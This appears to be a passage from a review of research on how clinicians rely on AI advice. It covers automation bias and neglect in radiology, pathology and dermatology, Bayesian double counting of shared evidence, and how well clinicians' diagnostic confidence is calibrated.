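Overall accuracy combines the benefits and harms of advice. To separate them, researchers record each clinician's answer before and after the advice, and look only at cases where either the clinician's first answer or the advice was right, but not both. Relative AI reliance is the share of initial errors that the clinician corrects when the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is the share of initially right answers that the clinician keeps when the advice is wrong. Ideally, both would be 100%. A clinician who always followed the advice would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and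 one who always ignored it would score the reverse. Per 1,000 films, the radiologist in the example corrects 117 of the 162 errors where the advice is right (72%) and keeps 40 of the 62 right answers where it is wrong (65%).

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both effects in 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, answering each one alone before seeing the answer from CORA, a language-model system that searches guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages it used. The physician judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one physician did worse with CORA than alone.

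| Physician's view of the cited passages | Own errors corrected when CORA was right | Own right answers kept when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
| All decisions | 110 of 171 (64.3%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

The bottom row shows that physicians took about two-thirds of the good advice when their first answer was wrong and resisted about two-thirds of the bad advice when it was right. They still abandoned 17 right answers, even though they had committed to an answer before seeing the advice, which is a simple form of cognitive forcing.

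The published counts also show how CORA changed the physicians' value as a safeguard. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. Before seeing its answer, physicians were right in 48 of those 92, or 52%. Afterwards they were right in 31, or 34%. In the remaining 44, where physician and system were both wrong, no physician ended up with the right answer. So a tool that raised average accuracy by almost 12 points also cut the share of its own errors that physicians caught by about a third. (CORA's accuracy on these decisions works out at 87.5%, so the physicians using it did worse than it would have done alone.)

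The upper rows of the table show that physicians were much more willing to accept an answer when they thought a citation backed it, whether or not the answer was right. They had some reason to, since CORA was right 92.9% of the time on questions where most raters found a supporting citation, compared with 65.8% on the others. But physicians who relied on citations had little protection against error when the cited passage dealt with the right disease or drug but did not establish the answer. Chanda and colleagues argue that such a citation may be more dangerous than none, because it makes a wrong answer look verifiable.

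That goes a little beyond the data. The study didn't assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those already half persuaded by it may have rated them more generously, so the ratings could be partly a result of persuasion and only partly a cause. The 34.8% comes from just 23 decisions, with a confidence interval from 17% to 53%. The study also didn't test a version of CORA without citations, so it can't show whether physicians would have resisted more of CORA's errors without them.

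### Explanations as a remedy

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), a randomised trial, tested whether explaining a model's predictions helps clinicians notice when the model is faulty. The trial recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's respiratory failure. Each participant assessed two cases without a model, as a baseline, and six with one. Three of the six came with predictions from a standard model, and the other three with predictions from a systematically biased model. Half of the participants also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

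Baseline accuracy was 73.0%. The standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. Explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 lost points, but the confidence interval (−2.7 to 7.2) is consistent with either a slight harm or a modest benefit.

The loss from the biased model was about four times as large as the gain from the standard one. Taken at face value, this means that a tool without explanations would make clinicians less accurate overall if more than about one in five of its predictions were biased in this way. This calculation requires a baseline, because an experiment that only compares right advice with wrong advice cannot show how much of the difference is help and how much is harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper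 on medical education, describes another simulated study with a baseline, in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered the accuracy of 223 health professionals significantly below baseline.

### Experience and training

The best-known figures on wrong advice in radiology come from an experiment without such a baseline. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings that guides the patient's next steps. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which helped make the system seem credible. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

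All groups chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right on 19.8% of films, moderately experienced ones on 24.8% and very experienced ones on 45.5%. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these films wrong. That group had only five members, with more than 15 years of experience on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The other groups had 11 each.

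Other studies disagree about how much experience protects clinicians from wrong advice. In the aneurysm study, false alarms did not sway the most experienced readers, but nine readers are too few to support a firm conclusion. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that training level had a very strong protective effect among 20 radiology residents, who worked from written descriptions of breast images. In the larger sample of Gaube and colleagues, each person saw two cases with wrong advice. Among radiologists and other physicians, 28% and 42% respectively misdiagnosed both cases, while 28% and 17% diagnosed both correctly. With only two cases per person, some of this variation must be due to luck. But none of the characteristics measured, including years of experience, predicted who would be susceptible, so a hospital would struggle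 to identify in advance the people who can safely check a model.

Teaching doctors about AI seems an obvious alternative, and one randomised trial is relevant to it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, registered a plan to measure automation bias in physicians using ChatGPT-4o, and Sánchez describes the trial that followed. Forty-four physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course, worked through six written cases and could consult the model's suggestions. For one group, the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the suggestions for three of the cases.

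The newsletter AI-Rx reports that the control group's accuracy was 84.9% and the other group's was 14 percentage points lower. It attributes the drop to AI exposure, but both groups had access to AI, and the difference between them was the planted errors. If the score covers all six cases and the whole loss fell on the three altered ones, the physicians shown the errors did about 28 points worse on those three. In either case, 20 hours of training did not prevent the drop. The trial had no untrained group, so it is unknown whether the training reduced it.

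### Time pressure in pathology

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts saw the same images again with an AI's estimate. In both rounds, they had only ten seconds each for half the images. The estimate matters because one kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. The researchers therefore counted an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%.

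The AI reduced the average error of the estimates from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. However, in 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the expert crossed the 25% line to agree with the AI, and more of these changes made a right answer wrong (38) than made a wrong answer right (29). These 38 errors account for the study's 7% rate of automation bias, which is in line with the 6% to 11% that an older review found in other medical fields.

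This 7% is far lower than Dratsch's results, but the figures aren't directly comparable because their denominators differ. Rosbach and colleagues divided by all 560 estimates, including the many in which the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. The physicians using CORA would have a rate of 2% (17 of 736) by that method, but their rate is 35% (17 of 48) among cases in which they were right at first and the AI was wrong. The 38 also includes some noise, because experts who estimate the same image twice will sometimes give answers on opposite sides of a cutoff even without advice. The experiment had no second round without AI to show how often this happens.

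These reversals were equally common with and without time pressure, with 19 in each condition. Time pressure may have made them worse. The average error in the reversed cases was 28 points with the countdown and 19 without it, but 19 cases per condition are too few for a firm comparison. A regression on all the experts' estimates gives better evidence. Without time pressure, the experts gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.41 and their own earlier estimate 0.57. Under time pressure, the weights were almost equal, at 0.48 for the AI's estimate and 0.50 for their own. The experts relied less on the AI when its estimate was poor, but they still moved towards it.

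Experts' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were resisting the AI's advice. Those who had felt sure of their unaided estimates relied slightly less on the AI. But they felt more confident with the AI than without it, and the more confident they felt in an assisted answer, the more closely it tended to match the AI's. A pathologist's confidence therefore can't be interpreted the same way once she has seen the AI's estimate.

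### Relying too little

Clinicians in the same experiments also often rejected correct advice. The pathologists studied by Rosbach and colleagues seemed reluctant to accept advice that contradicted their first estimate, whether or not it was right, and the researchers conclude that automation bias was not the main bias. The kidney specialists in the trial described earlier were an extreme case, rarely following bad advice but leaving much of the good advice unused. The nurses and physicians in the study by Choudhury and colleagues accepted half of the wrong recommendations, yet they still rejected about 16% of the right ones (112 of 680), a figure that includes some missing responses counted as rejections.

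In the CORA study, physicians lost more right answers through under-reliance than through over-reliance. They failed to take correct advice in 61 of the 171 cases in which they needed it, and in another 17 cases they abandoned a right answer after receiving wrong advice. The two failure rates were almost identical, at about 36% and 35%, but CORA was usually right, so physicians had far more chances to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice. Making physicians more suspicious of AI would probably have prevented some of the 17 errors but added to the 61.

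The same person can thus both distrust and over-trust AI within a few hours, and a single score for "trust in AI" will not separate the two. Part of the under-reliance may come from a general habit of giving a model's prediction too little weight. As with missed lesions and false alarms, the remedy depends on which mistake does more harm.

### Planted errors and real ones

Researchers plant errors because real ones are scarce. Chanda and colleagues used CORA's own mistakes and found only 48 cases among 736 decisions in which the physician was right and CORA was wrong. If CORA had erred in 1% of cases instead of 12.5%, they would have needed about 9,200 decisions to collect 48 such cases.

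A planted error may not resemble a real one. An experimenter can assign a wrong category to an easy mammogram, whereas a real model errs more often on hard ones, where the radiologist is less sure of her own reading. A real model's errors can also be obviously absurd. Rosbach and colleagues avoided the problem by using the output of a trained cell detector. Because the images came from different sources, the detector was highly accurate on about half of them and substantially wrong on many of the rest.

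The mix of cases is also unrealistic. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, gave radiologists equal numbers of women with and without cancer, partly to see how the high proportion of cancers would affect them. In the large Swedish screening trial that Sánchez reviews, radiologists found between five and seven cancers per 1,000 women. Radiologists who expect cancer in half the cases probably search, and respond to a missing prompt, differently from those who expect it in one case in a couple of hundred. Participants may also be careless because no patient comes to harm in an experiment, although radiologists at work face interruptions and a backlog, which a ten-second countdown only crudely imitates.

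The error rate is the hardest of these to correct for. Wrong suggestions made up 30% of Dratsch's test set and just over half of Choudhury's cases, and Sánchez notes that Dratsch's rate is far above that of systems in clinical use. Such frequent errors should make people more cautious, especially in Choudhury's study, where participants learned after each case whether the recommendation had been correct. A radiologist whose system has been right for the last 300 films has more reason to trust it and less practice at catching its errors. She might follow a larger share of those errors than the participants in any of these experiments, though she would encounter far fewer errors overall.

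## How clinicians weigh a model's prediction against their own judgement

Most of those experiments treated advice as either right or wrong. Many models instead give a probability, and the radiologist must decide how much to change her own estimate in response. Researchers can use probability theory to calculate the correct change and compare it with the change radiologists make.

### Updating in odds

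The odds of a disease are the chance that a patient has it divided by the chance that she doesn't, so a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is the share of patients with the disease who show the evidence, divided by the share of patients without the disease who show it.

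new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose 10% of the patients sent for an X-ray have a disease. The radiologist sees a faint shadow, which appears in 80% of patients with the disease and 20% of those without it. The likelihood ratio is 80/20 = 4, so the odds of disease rise from 1:9 to 4:9, which is a probability of 4/13, or 31%.

She then learns that a model has flagged the film. The model flags 90% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it, so its likelihood ratio is 9. If she multiplies her odds again, this time by 9, they become 36 to 9, a probability of 80%.

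That second multiplication is wrong because the model works from the same film she does, and the shadow she noticed probably triggered its flag too. It would be right if the model used unrelated evidence, such as a blood sample. She needs the model's likelihood ratio among patients whose films show such a shadow. Suppose that, among these patients, the model flags 96% of those with the disease and 32% of those without it. The ratio is then 3, the odds are 12 to 9, and the correct probability of disease is 57%.

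Counting patients gives the same result. Of 10,000 patients, 1,000 have the disease and 9,000 don't. The shadow appears in 800 of those with the disease and 1,800 of those without it. The model flags 768 of the 800 and 576 of the 1,800, so 1,344 patients have both a shadow and a flag. Of these, 768 have the disease, or 57%. A radiologist who puts the chance at 80% has counted the shadow twice, once in her own reading and once in the model's flag.

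When a clinician and a model rely on the same evidence, a prediction that would otherwise raise her estimate can be a reason to lower it. Suppose a finding is present in 15% of patients and a well-calibrated model gives this patient a 30% chance. By itself, the prediction is a reason to raise the estimate above 15%. But if the film already looks strongly abnormal to her, she would expect the model to give a much higher number when the finding is present, so 30% should lower her estimate. She will mistakenly raise it if she treats the prediction as independent evidence.

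People can also give a model's evidence the wrong weight. Economists represent this by raising the likelihood ratio to a power b, where 1 gives the model full weight and 0 ignores it. With b = 0.5, a ratio of 9 shrinks to its square root, 3. A radiologist who double-counts the shadow but gives the model half weight therefore arrives at the correct answer, 57%, because her two mistakes cancel. If she then gives half weight to a model that works from a blood sample and really does add a factor of 9, she again arrives at 57%, but the correct answer is 80%.

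| | Model reads the same film | Model has independent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 57% | 80% |
| Treats the model as independent, full weight | 80% | 80% |
| Treats the model as independent, half weight | 57% | 57% |

A model's accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to its value as an adviser. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) separates the value of a model's information by itself from the value it adds to what the human already knows. The added value can be close to zero if the model mostly repeats the clinician's evidence, but it can also exceed the stand-alone value. In the example, her reading alone supports a probability of 31% and the flag alone 50%. If the two were independent, together they would support 80%, which might justify a treatment that neither could justify alone.

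### The experiment with 227 radiologists

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) measured both mistakes in 227 professional radiologists. Most were recruited through companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals, and 33 came from a Vietnamese hospital group. About 60% had used AI tools for radiology before. The 324 cases came from past patients at Stanford's hospitals. The AI, a 2019 model trained on the CheXpert X-rays, estimated the probability of each finding on a list from the image alone.

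Each radiologist read X-rays under four conditions: alone, with the patient's history, with the AI's probabilities, and with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. For each finding, the radiologist used a slider labelled from "highly unlikely" to "highly likely" to give the probability that it was present, and said whether she would recommend treatment or follow-up.

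To estimate how a radiologist's judgement changes with AI, the researchers needed the same person's reading of the same film with and without it, but a radiologist may remember the first reading. They therefore used three designs. In the largest, 159 radiologists read films from 15 patients in each condition and never saw a patient twice. The 33 Vietnamese radiologists read films from 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same film. Another 35 radiologists read films from 50 patients without the AI and then again with it.

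The reference standard came from five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital. A finding counted as present if their average probability for it was above 50%. The main results concern two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

By this standard, the AI outperformed 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC was 0.85, meaning it had an 85% chance of giving a higher score to a random patient with the finding than to a random patient without it. Statistically combining the AI's prediction with the radiologist's unaided estimate raised the AUC to 0.88, so the radiologists' estimates contained information that the AI's predictions lacked.

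With the AI's probabilities on screen, the clinicians' estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's but, on average, no closer to the reference standard. Their average distance from the standard was 0.226 without the AI or the patient's history. The AI changed it by +0.003, which is indistinguishable from zero, while the patient's history reduced it by 0.009, or 4%. Readings also took about 4% longer with the AI.

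The average effect was flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. The AI helped when it was confident that a finding was absent and did harm when its prediction was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but it reduced accuracy among those who had been confident that a finding was absent. An informative prediction would not, on average, reduce the accuracy of someone who combined the evidence correctly, so the radiologists must have been making a systematic error.

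### Two errors in the same reading

Agarwal and colleagues estimated the radiologists' weights with a formula much like the one above:

final odds = (model's likelihood ratio)^b × (radiologist's own odds)^d

Correct updating requires b = d = 1 and a likelihood ratio that accounts for what the radiologist has already seen. The best-fitting version had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, and used the ratio for the AI alone, as if the AI's reading were independent of the radiologist's. The radiologists thus seemed to double-count the shared evidence and to give the AI far too little weight relative to their own judgement. The paper calls the second error automation neglect, the reverse of automation bias. With these weights, the radiologist in the worked example would report 46%, above her unaided 31% but below the correct 57%.

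Underweighting the AI could not have caused the harm by itself. A person who gives the AI too little weight, but allows for the overlap and weighs her own evidence correctly, still benefits because she adjusts her estimate in the right direction, though not far enough. Neglecting the overlap can make her adjust it too far or in the wrong direction. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, whereas correct updating would have lowered them.

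The researchers also grouped the readings by the expected effect of double counting. In 22.5% of readings, it would push the radiologist in the wrong direction, and there the AI increased the distance from the standard by 0.042. In 52.4%, it would push her in the right direction but might push her too far, and the distance increased by 0.032. In the other 25.1%, double counting should do no harm, and the distance fell by 0.095. Weighted by their shares, these effects nearly cancel, which is why the average distance barely changed.

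### Who should read which cases

The researchers then used the AI's prediction to work out who should decide each case: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who can see the prediction. They assumed each human reading costs $10 and varied the cost of a missed finding. For airspace opacity, if a miss costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If a miss is very costly, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, and in most of these they should work without the AI. If radiologists updated correctly on the prediction, most of the costly cases would instead go to a radiologist who sees it.

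The AI's predictions helped radiologists mainly when it was confident that a film showed no abnormality, and on those films the AI alone did better than a radiologist using it. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better without its predictions. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go to either the AI or a radiologist, rather than to a radiologist using AI.

That conclusion assumes that a hospital is allowed to let software decide alone. If a radiologist has to read every film, the hospital can only choose when to show her the prediction, and the same results suggest showing it when the AI's confidence is high and hiding it when it is low. The calculation also considers one finding at a time, although radiologists look for many at once, and it assumes that they would read the cases sent to them as they did in the experiment. They might read them differently because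 they would know that the AI's confidence was low for those cases.

### How much depends on the choices in the study

The weights depend heavily on how one interprets the slider responses. When the researchers corrected the radiologists' unaided estimates for over- or under-confidence, b rose to 0.60 and d fell to 0.64, giving the AI's evidence and the radiologist's own nearly equal weight. With these weights, the radiologist in the example would report 69%, which is above the correct answer instead of below it. The version with double counting still fitted best, so the evidence for double counting is considerably stronger than the evidence that radiologists give the AI less weight than their own reading.

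Agarwal and colleagues had to infer double counting, because nobody can observe what a radiologist took from the image. They used her unaided probabilities for all the findings as a stand-in for that information, and used machine learning to estimate what the AI's prediction added to it. Their November 2025 version used a different method for this step and reached the same conclusions. But if her probabilities don't reflect something in the image that both she and the AI used, the estimate of the overlap will be wrong.

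*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) also directly challenges the formula. In its experiment, 377 US residents judged from photographs whether people were over 21, before and after an AI recommended "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21". Under the formula, the recommendation multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, which moves a probability near 50% a lot and an extreme one very little. For example, a factor of 4 raises 50% to 80%, but 2% only to about 8%. Participants instead changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted something they had been nearly sure of, and hardly at all when it agreed with them.

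The odds formula captured 42% of the predictable variation in participants' average answers, while two rival formulas each captured over 90%. One rival assumes that people keep their belief if it is consistent with the recommendation, and otherwise move part of the way towards the nearest belief that is. The odds formula still described about a third of individual participants better than a version of that rival did. The participants were also lay people who saw only a verdict, whereas the radiologists saw a probability. This challenge to the formula doesn't change the measured effects of AI on the radiologists or the results on who should read which cases, because the researchers calculated both directly from the readings, without the formula.

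The reference standard matters more. The AI ranks at the 78th percentile of radiologists under the original standard, but at the 43rd when the standard is the average of the other participants who had the patient's history. The second standard probably favours the radiologists, since people from the same pool tend to agree with one another. But restricting the original standard to clear-cut cases also lowers the AI's rank, to the 61st percentile. The AI's average effect ranges from a slight benefit to a modest harm, depending on the standard. The number of cases the AI should decide alone is much less certain, because it depends on how good the AI is compared with the radiologists.

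Measuring performance by distance from a yes-or-no standard also rewards overconfidence. If 20% of similar patients have a finding, a radiologist who reports 20% for each of them is off by 0.32 on average, while one who reports 5% is off by only 0.23. An AI prediction that moved her from 5% to the correct 20% would therefore count as harm. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because uncertain predictions also led to more wrong decisions about follow-up, and the researchers calculate that correct updating would have improved the same score.

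Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, scored the same 227 radiologists on yes-or-no accuracy across 15 findings and got a slightly more favourable result. They were right 90.09% of the time without AI and 90.61% with it. Most of these findings are rare, so a reader who answered "no" every time would also score above 90%, which makes the half-point gain hard to interpret. Less accurate radiologists gained more, as did those whose confidence better matched their accuracy, although the association with confidence was not significant in several alternative analyses.

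*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) also reused data from the 159 radiologists in the largest design to test a rule for choosing among the same three arrangements. When no weight was given to human time, the rule improved on the paper's benchmark policy by about 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. As that weight increased, the rule ended up using the AI alone. This supports choosing case by case, but neither reanalysis tested new radiologists.

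A different AI could also change the balance. A system that also read the patient's history would have some of the information that only the radiologists had, so its evidence would overlap more with theirs. In the theoretical model of Amin and colleagues, people who double-count shared evidence benefit from AI assistance when the overlap is small. With a moderate overlap, a weak AI makes their decisions worse and only a strong one helps. With a large overlap, the best arrangement is always either the human alone or the AI alone. If the AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better, the AI alone eventually performs best in all three cases. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their result applies to generative AI, which can do much more than supply a probability.

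### Whether radiologists could learn

Before starting, the participants read how the tool worked and how accurate it was, looked at 50 example films with its predictions, and had to answer comprehension questions correctly. Afterwards, only 16% said they thought the tool was inaccurate. A $120 bonus for accuracy made no detectable difference to performance, and the Vietnamese radiologists used the AI no better in their later sessions than in their first.

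A few sessions are very little compared with years of daily use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. Patient mortality did not change. Underweighting may fade with use, but the study was not an experiment, and it measured agreement with the AI, not accuracy. The radiologists may have learned when the AI was right, or they may have checked it less.

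Telling people how accurate a model is may not be enough. Kovach and colleagues gave about half of their participants the AI's overall accuracy and how often it gave each recommendation for people over and under 21. These participants showed much the same mix of updating styles as those who didn't get this information. From such figures, the radiologist in the worked example would learn the factor of 9, but she needs the factor of 3. To learn that, she would need feedback on films she had read before seeing the model's output, sorted by what she had seen in them. Agarwal and colleagues did not test feedback or longer training, and I know of no trial that has tested this kind of feedback.

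Training that corrected only one of the errors could make estimates less accurate. With the weights from the main analysis, the radiologist in the example reports 46%, which is 11 points too low. If she learned to give the AI and her own reading full weight but learned nothing about overlap, she would report 80%, which is 23 points too high.

A hospital could instead have the radiologist record her own probability first, then have software combine it with the AI's using a rule fitted to past cases. The AUC of 0.88 suggests how well such a rule might perform. But radiologists who know that a formula will adjust their estimates may start to misreport them, for instance by entering 95% when they believe 80%. A rule fitted to their earlier, more honest estimates would then give the wrong result.

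## How sure clinicians are, and how often experts disagree

A rule that combines a radiologist's probability with a model's can work only if the radiologist's probability is informative. *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare* (Aiyer, Higham and Yeung) reviewed 77 studies of diagnostic confidence. Only 33 analysed calibration, and they found little evidence that confidence matches accuracy, even among experienced clinicians.

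### Scoring confidence

Most of the 77 studies asked clinicians to rate their confidence on a numerical scale, usually from 1 to 10 or 1 to 100. Three used words, such as "not sure" and "certain", and four had clinicians mark a point on a line. Words are hard to score because one doctor's "fairly sure" may mean 60% and another's 90%. Rating scales have a similar problem, since a doctor who circles 7 out of 10 isn't necessarily claiming to be right seven times in ten. Researchers can check stated probabilities directly against how often doctors are right.

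The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the judgements into bins by stated confidence, often ten bins of equal width, as in *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*. In each bin, they compare the average stated confidence with the share of answers that were right, and then average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

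Here n_b is the number of judgements in bin b and N is the total number. Suppose a doctor makes ten diagnoses at 90% confidence and seven are right. The gap in that bin is |0.7 − 0.9| = 0.20, which is also her ECE if she made no other diagnoses. If she also makes 30 diagnoses at 60% confidence and gets 18 right, the second bin has no gap, and her ECE falls to (10/40) × 0.20 = 0.05.

A simpler measure is the over–under index, which is average confidence minus average accuracy. Roemer and colleagues used it for the students in their rheumatology trial. It shows whether someone is overconfident or underconfident on average, but opposite errors cancel out. A doctor who makes ten diagnoses at 90% confidence and ten at 50%, and gets seven right in each group, has an index of zero but an ECE of 0.20.

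A doctor can have a perfect ECE without knowing which of her answers are wrong. If she says 70% for every patient and is right about 70% of them, her ECE is zero, but her confidence doesn't help identify which cases to check. Some studies compare her confidence when she is right with her confidence when she is wrong, a measure called resolution. The Brier score depends on both calibration and resolution. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The ten diagnoses at 90% score 0.25, and would have scored 0.21 at 70%. The Brier score and ECE can rank the same systems differently. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark*, a comparison of two language models on blistering diseases of the mouth, Claude had the better Brier score and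 Gemini the better ECE.

Ten diagnoses are too few to measure one doctor's calibration. A doctor who is 90% confident in each diagnosis, and is right 90% of the time in the long run, will still get seven or fewer right in about 7% of sets of ten. Her expected calibration error (ECE) would average about 0.07 across all sets of ten, although her calibration is perfect. Experiments that give each clinician a handful of cases can therefore describe the calibration of a group, but not of a particular doctor.

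### Easy and hard cases

*Bold and Wrong*, published by the malpractice insurer CRICO, describes a 2013 study in which Meyer and colleagues asked 118 US internists to diagnose two easier and two harder written cases each. The internists received each case in four instalments, from the patient's history to the definitive test results. After each instalment, they listed up to three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. They diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence was only 0.8 points lower on the harder cases (6.4, compared with 7.2).

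The internists' accuracy fell by about 50 points from the easier cases to the harder ones, but their confidence hardly changed. If they meant their confidence ratings as percentages, which they may not have, they were overconfident by 17 points on the easier cases and by 58 on the harder ones. There were only two harder cases, and Hardeep Singh, one of the researchers, calls them "extremely hard", so the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy may not be typical.

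Newer evidence from dentistry shows a milder version of the same pattern. In *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*, accuracy ranged from 69.8% on the easiest of seven cases to 34.9% on the hardest, while average confidence per case stayed between 6.1 and 7.2 out of 10. *Periodontal precision*, a study of how dentists in Asian countries classify gum disease, is more encouraging. More confident participants tended to be more accurate, though the correlation was moderate (0.36), with confidence accounting for about 13% of the variation in accuracy. Because this correlation compares dentists with one another, a hospital could use it to guess which dentist to trust, but it doesn't show that a dentist can tell which of her own answers are right.

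One reason for the mismatch is that confidence seems to grow with the amount of information, whether or not the information helps. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* describes an experiment in which Oskamp gave clinicians information about a single patient in stages. Their confidence rose substantially at each stage, but their accuracy improved only modestly. Aiyer and colleagues also cite a finding that clinicians became more confident after receiving extra details with no diagnostic value. A model's output is also extra information, so it might have the same effect.

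### Confidence after AI advice

*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested software that underlines passages in a child's records that match the diagnostic criteria for autism, then suggests a diagnosis. Twenty-one clinicians, about half of them still in training, each read four real cases, two with the software and two without, and decided whether to refer the child for an autism evaluation. They were right in 24 of 42 decisions (57%) with the software and 28 of 42 (67%) without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet their average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 2, was higher with the software (1.33) than without it (1.09). Their confidence was no lower when the software's suggestion was wrong (1.40) than when it was right (1.31).

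Most of the rise in confidence came from the ten participants who had not finished their training. Their average confidence rose from 0.70 to 1.15, while their accuracy fell from 65% to 55%. When the software was wrong, they got none of their four decisions right, whereas the fully trained clinicians got four of six right.

These numbers are very small, and the evidence is weaker than the paper's discussion suggests. The paper describes the overall rise in confidence as significant there, but the p-value is 0.058, just above the usual cutoff. The analysis also treats the 84 decisions as if 84 different people had made them. In one case, the researchers accidentally left in a sentence stating that the child had autism. The software suggested otherwise, and only two of the six clinicians who used it on that case were right, compared with three of six without it.

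A larger study of mammography had a more favourable result. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten radiology residents rated 223 breasts on the BI-RADS scale. Four weeks later, they rated them again with access to an AI's output and their own first ratings. Their average confidence rose from 3.95 to 4.16 on a five-point scale, but their exact agreement with the expert reference standard rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%.

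That comparison probably understates how useful the AI was. Doctors consider a biopsy when a breast is rated BI-RADS 4 or above. With the AI's output, the residents gave a rating in this range to 82.3% of the breasts that the experts had rated 4 or above, up from 72.0%, with no noticeable increase in false alarms. Their agreement with the experts therefore improved on the distinction that matters most to the patient, though not on the finer scale.

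The residents' reasons for changing their confidence are more worrying. In 325 readings, a resident changed the confidence rating but kept the same category. In 271 of these, the resident's stated reason was that they trusted the AI over their initial judgement, and in only 18 it was that the AI had highlighted a finding they had overlooked. No group read the films twice without AI, so part of the overall rise may come from seeing them again.

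AI advice doesn't always make people more confident. Aiyer and colleagues found nine papers with mixed results on earlier decision support systems. In one, confidence and accuracy rose together. In two others, doctors were less confident in decisions that used the system's recommendation.

### Who asks for a second opinion

In everyday practice, nobody tells a doctor at the time that she is wrong, so her own doubt is often the only signal that she should order another test or ask a colleague. In Meyer's study, more confident physicians requested fewer additional tests. Physicians asked for more reference material on harder cases but, according to CRICO, mostly did not seek more tests or consultations. Aiyer and colleagues cite a study in which less confident hospital doctors ordered more tests, and another in which better-calibrated pathologists were more likely to request further tests when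 unsure. But they also cite one in which more confident doctors referred more patients to specialists.

A tool that makes a doctor more accurate can still leave more of her mistakes unreviewed if it also makes her more confident. Imagine a radiologist who makes 20 mistakes in 100 difficult cases. She has doubts about 12 of the 20 and shows those films to a colleague, so 8 mistakes go unreviewed. With an AI, she makes 16 mistakes but has doubts about 6 of them, so 10 go unreviewed, even though a study that measured only her accuracy would record an improvement.

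Some interventions seem to improve calibration. In the studies that Aiyer and colleagues reviewed, asking clinicians to consider alternative diagnoses made them more accurate and better calibrated, and feedback during a training period also helped. Asking them to reflect without further guidance did not help. A hospital could also send a random sample of cases for a second reading, so that checks don't depend on the first reader having doubts.

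### One answer from several experts

Researchers need to know when a clinician was wrong before they can call her overconfident. The mammography study counted a resident as right when she agreed with two breast radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience. The two radiologists rated the films separately, then settled their disagreements in a joint review, which is called adjudication. The standard did not include biopsy results. The other common method is to take a majority vote among several experts.

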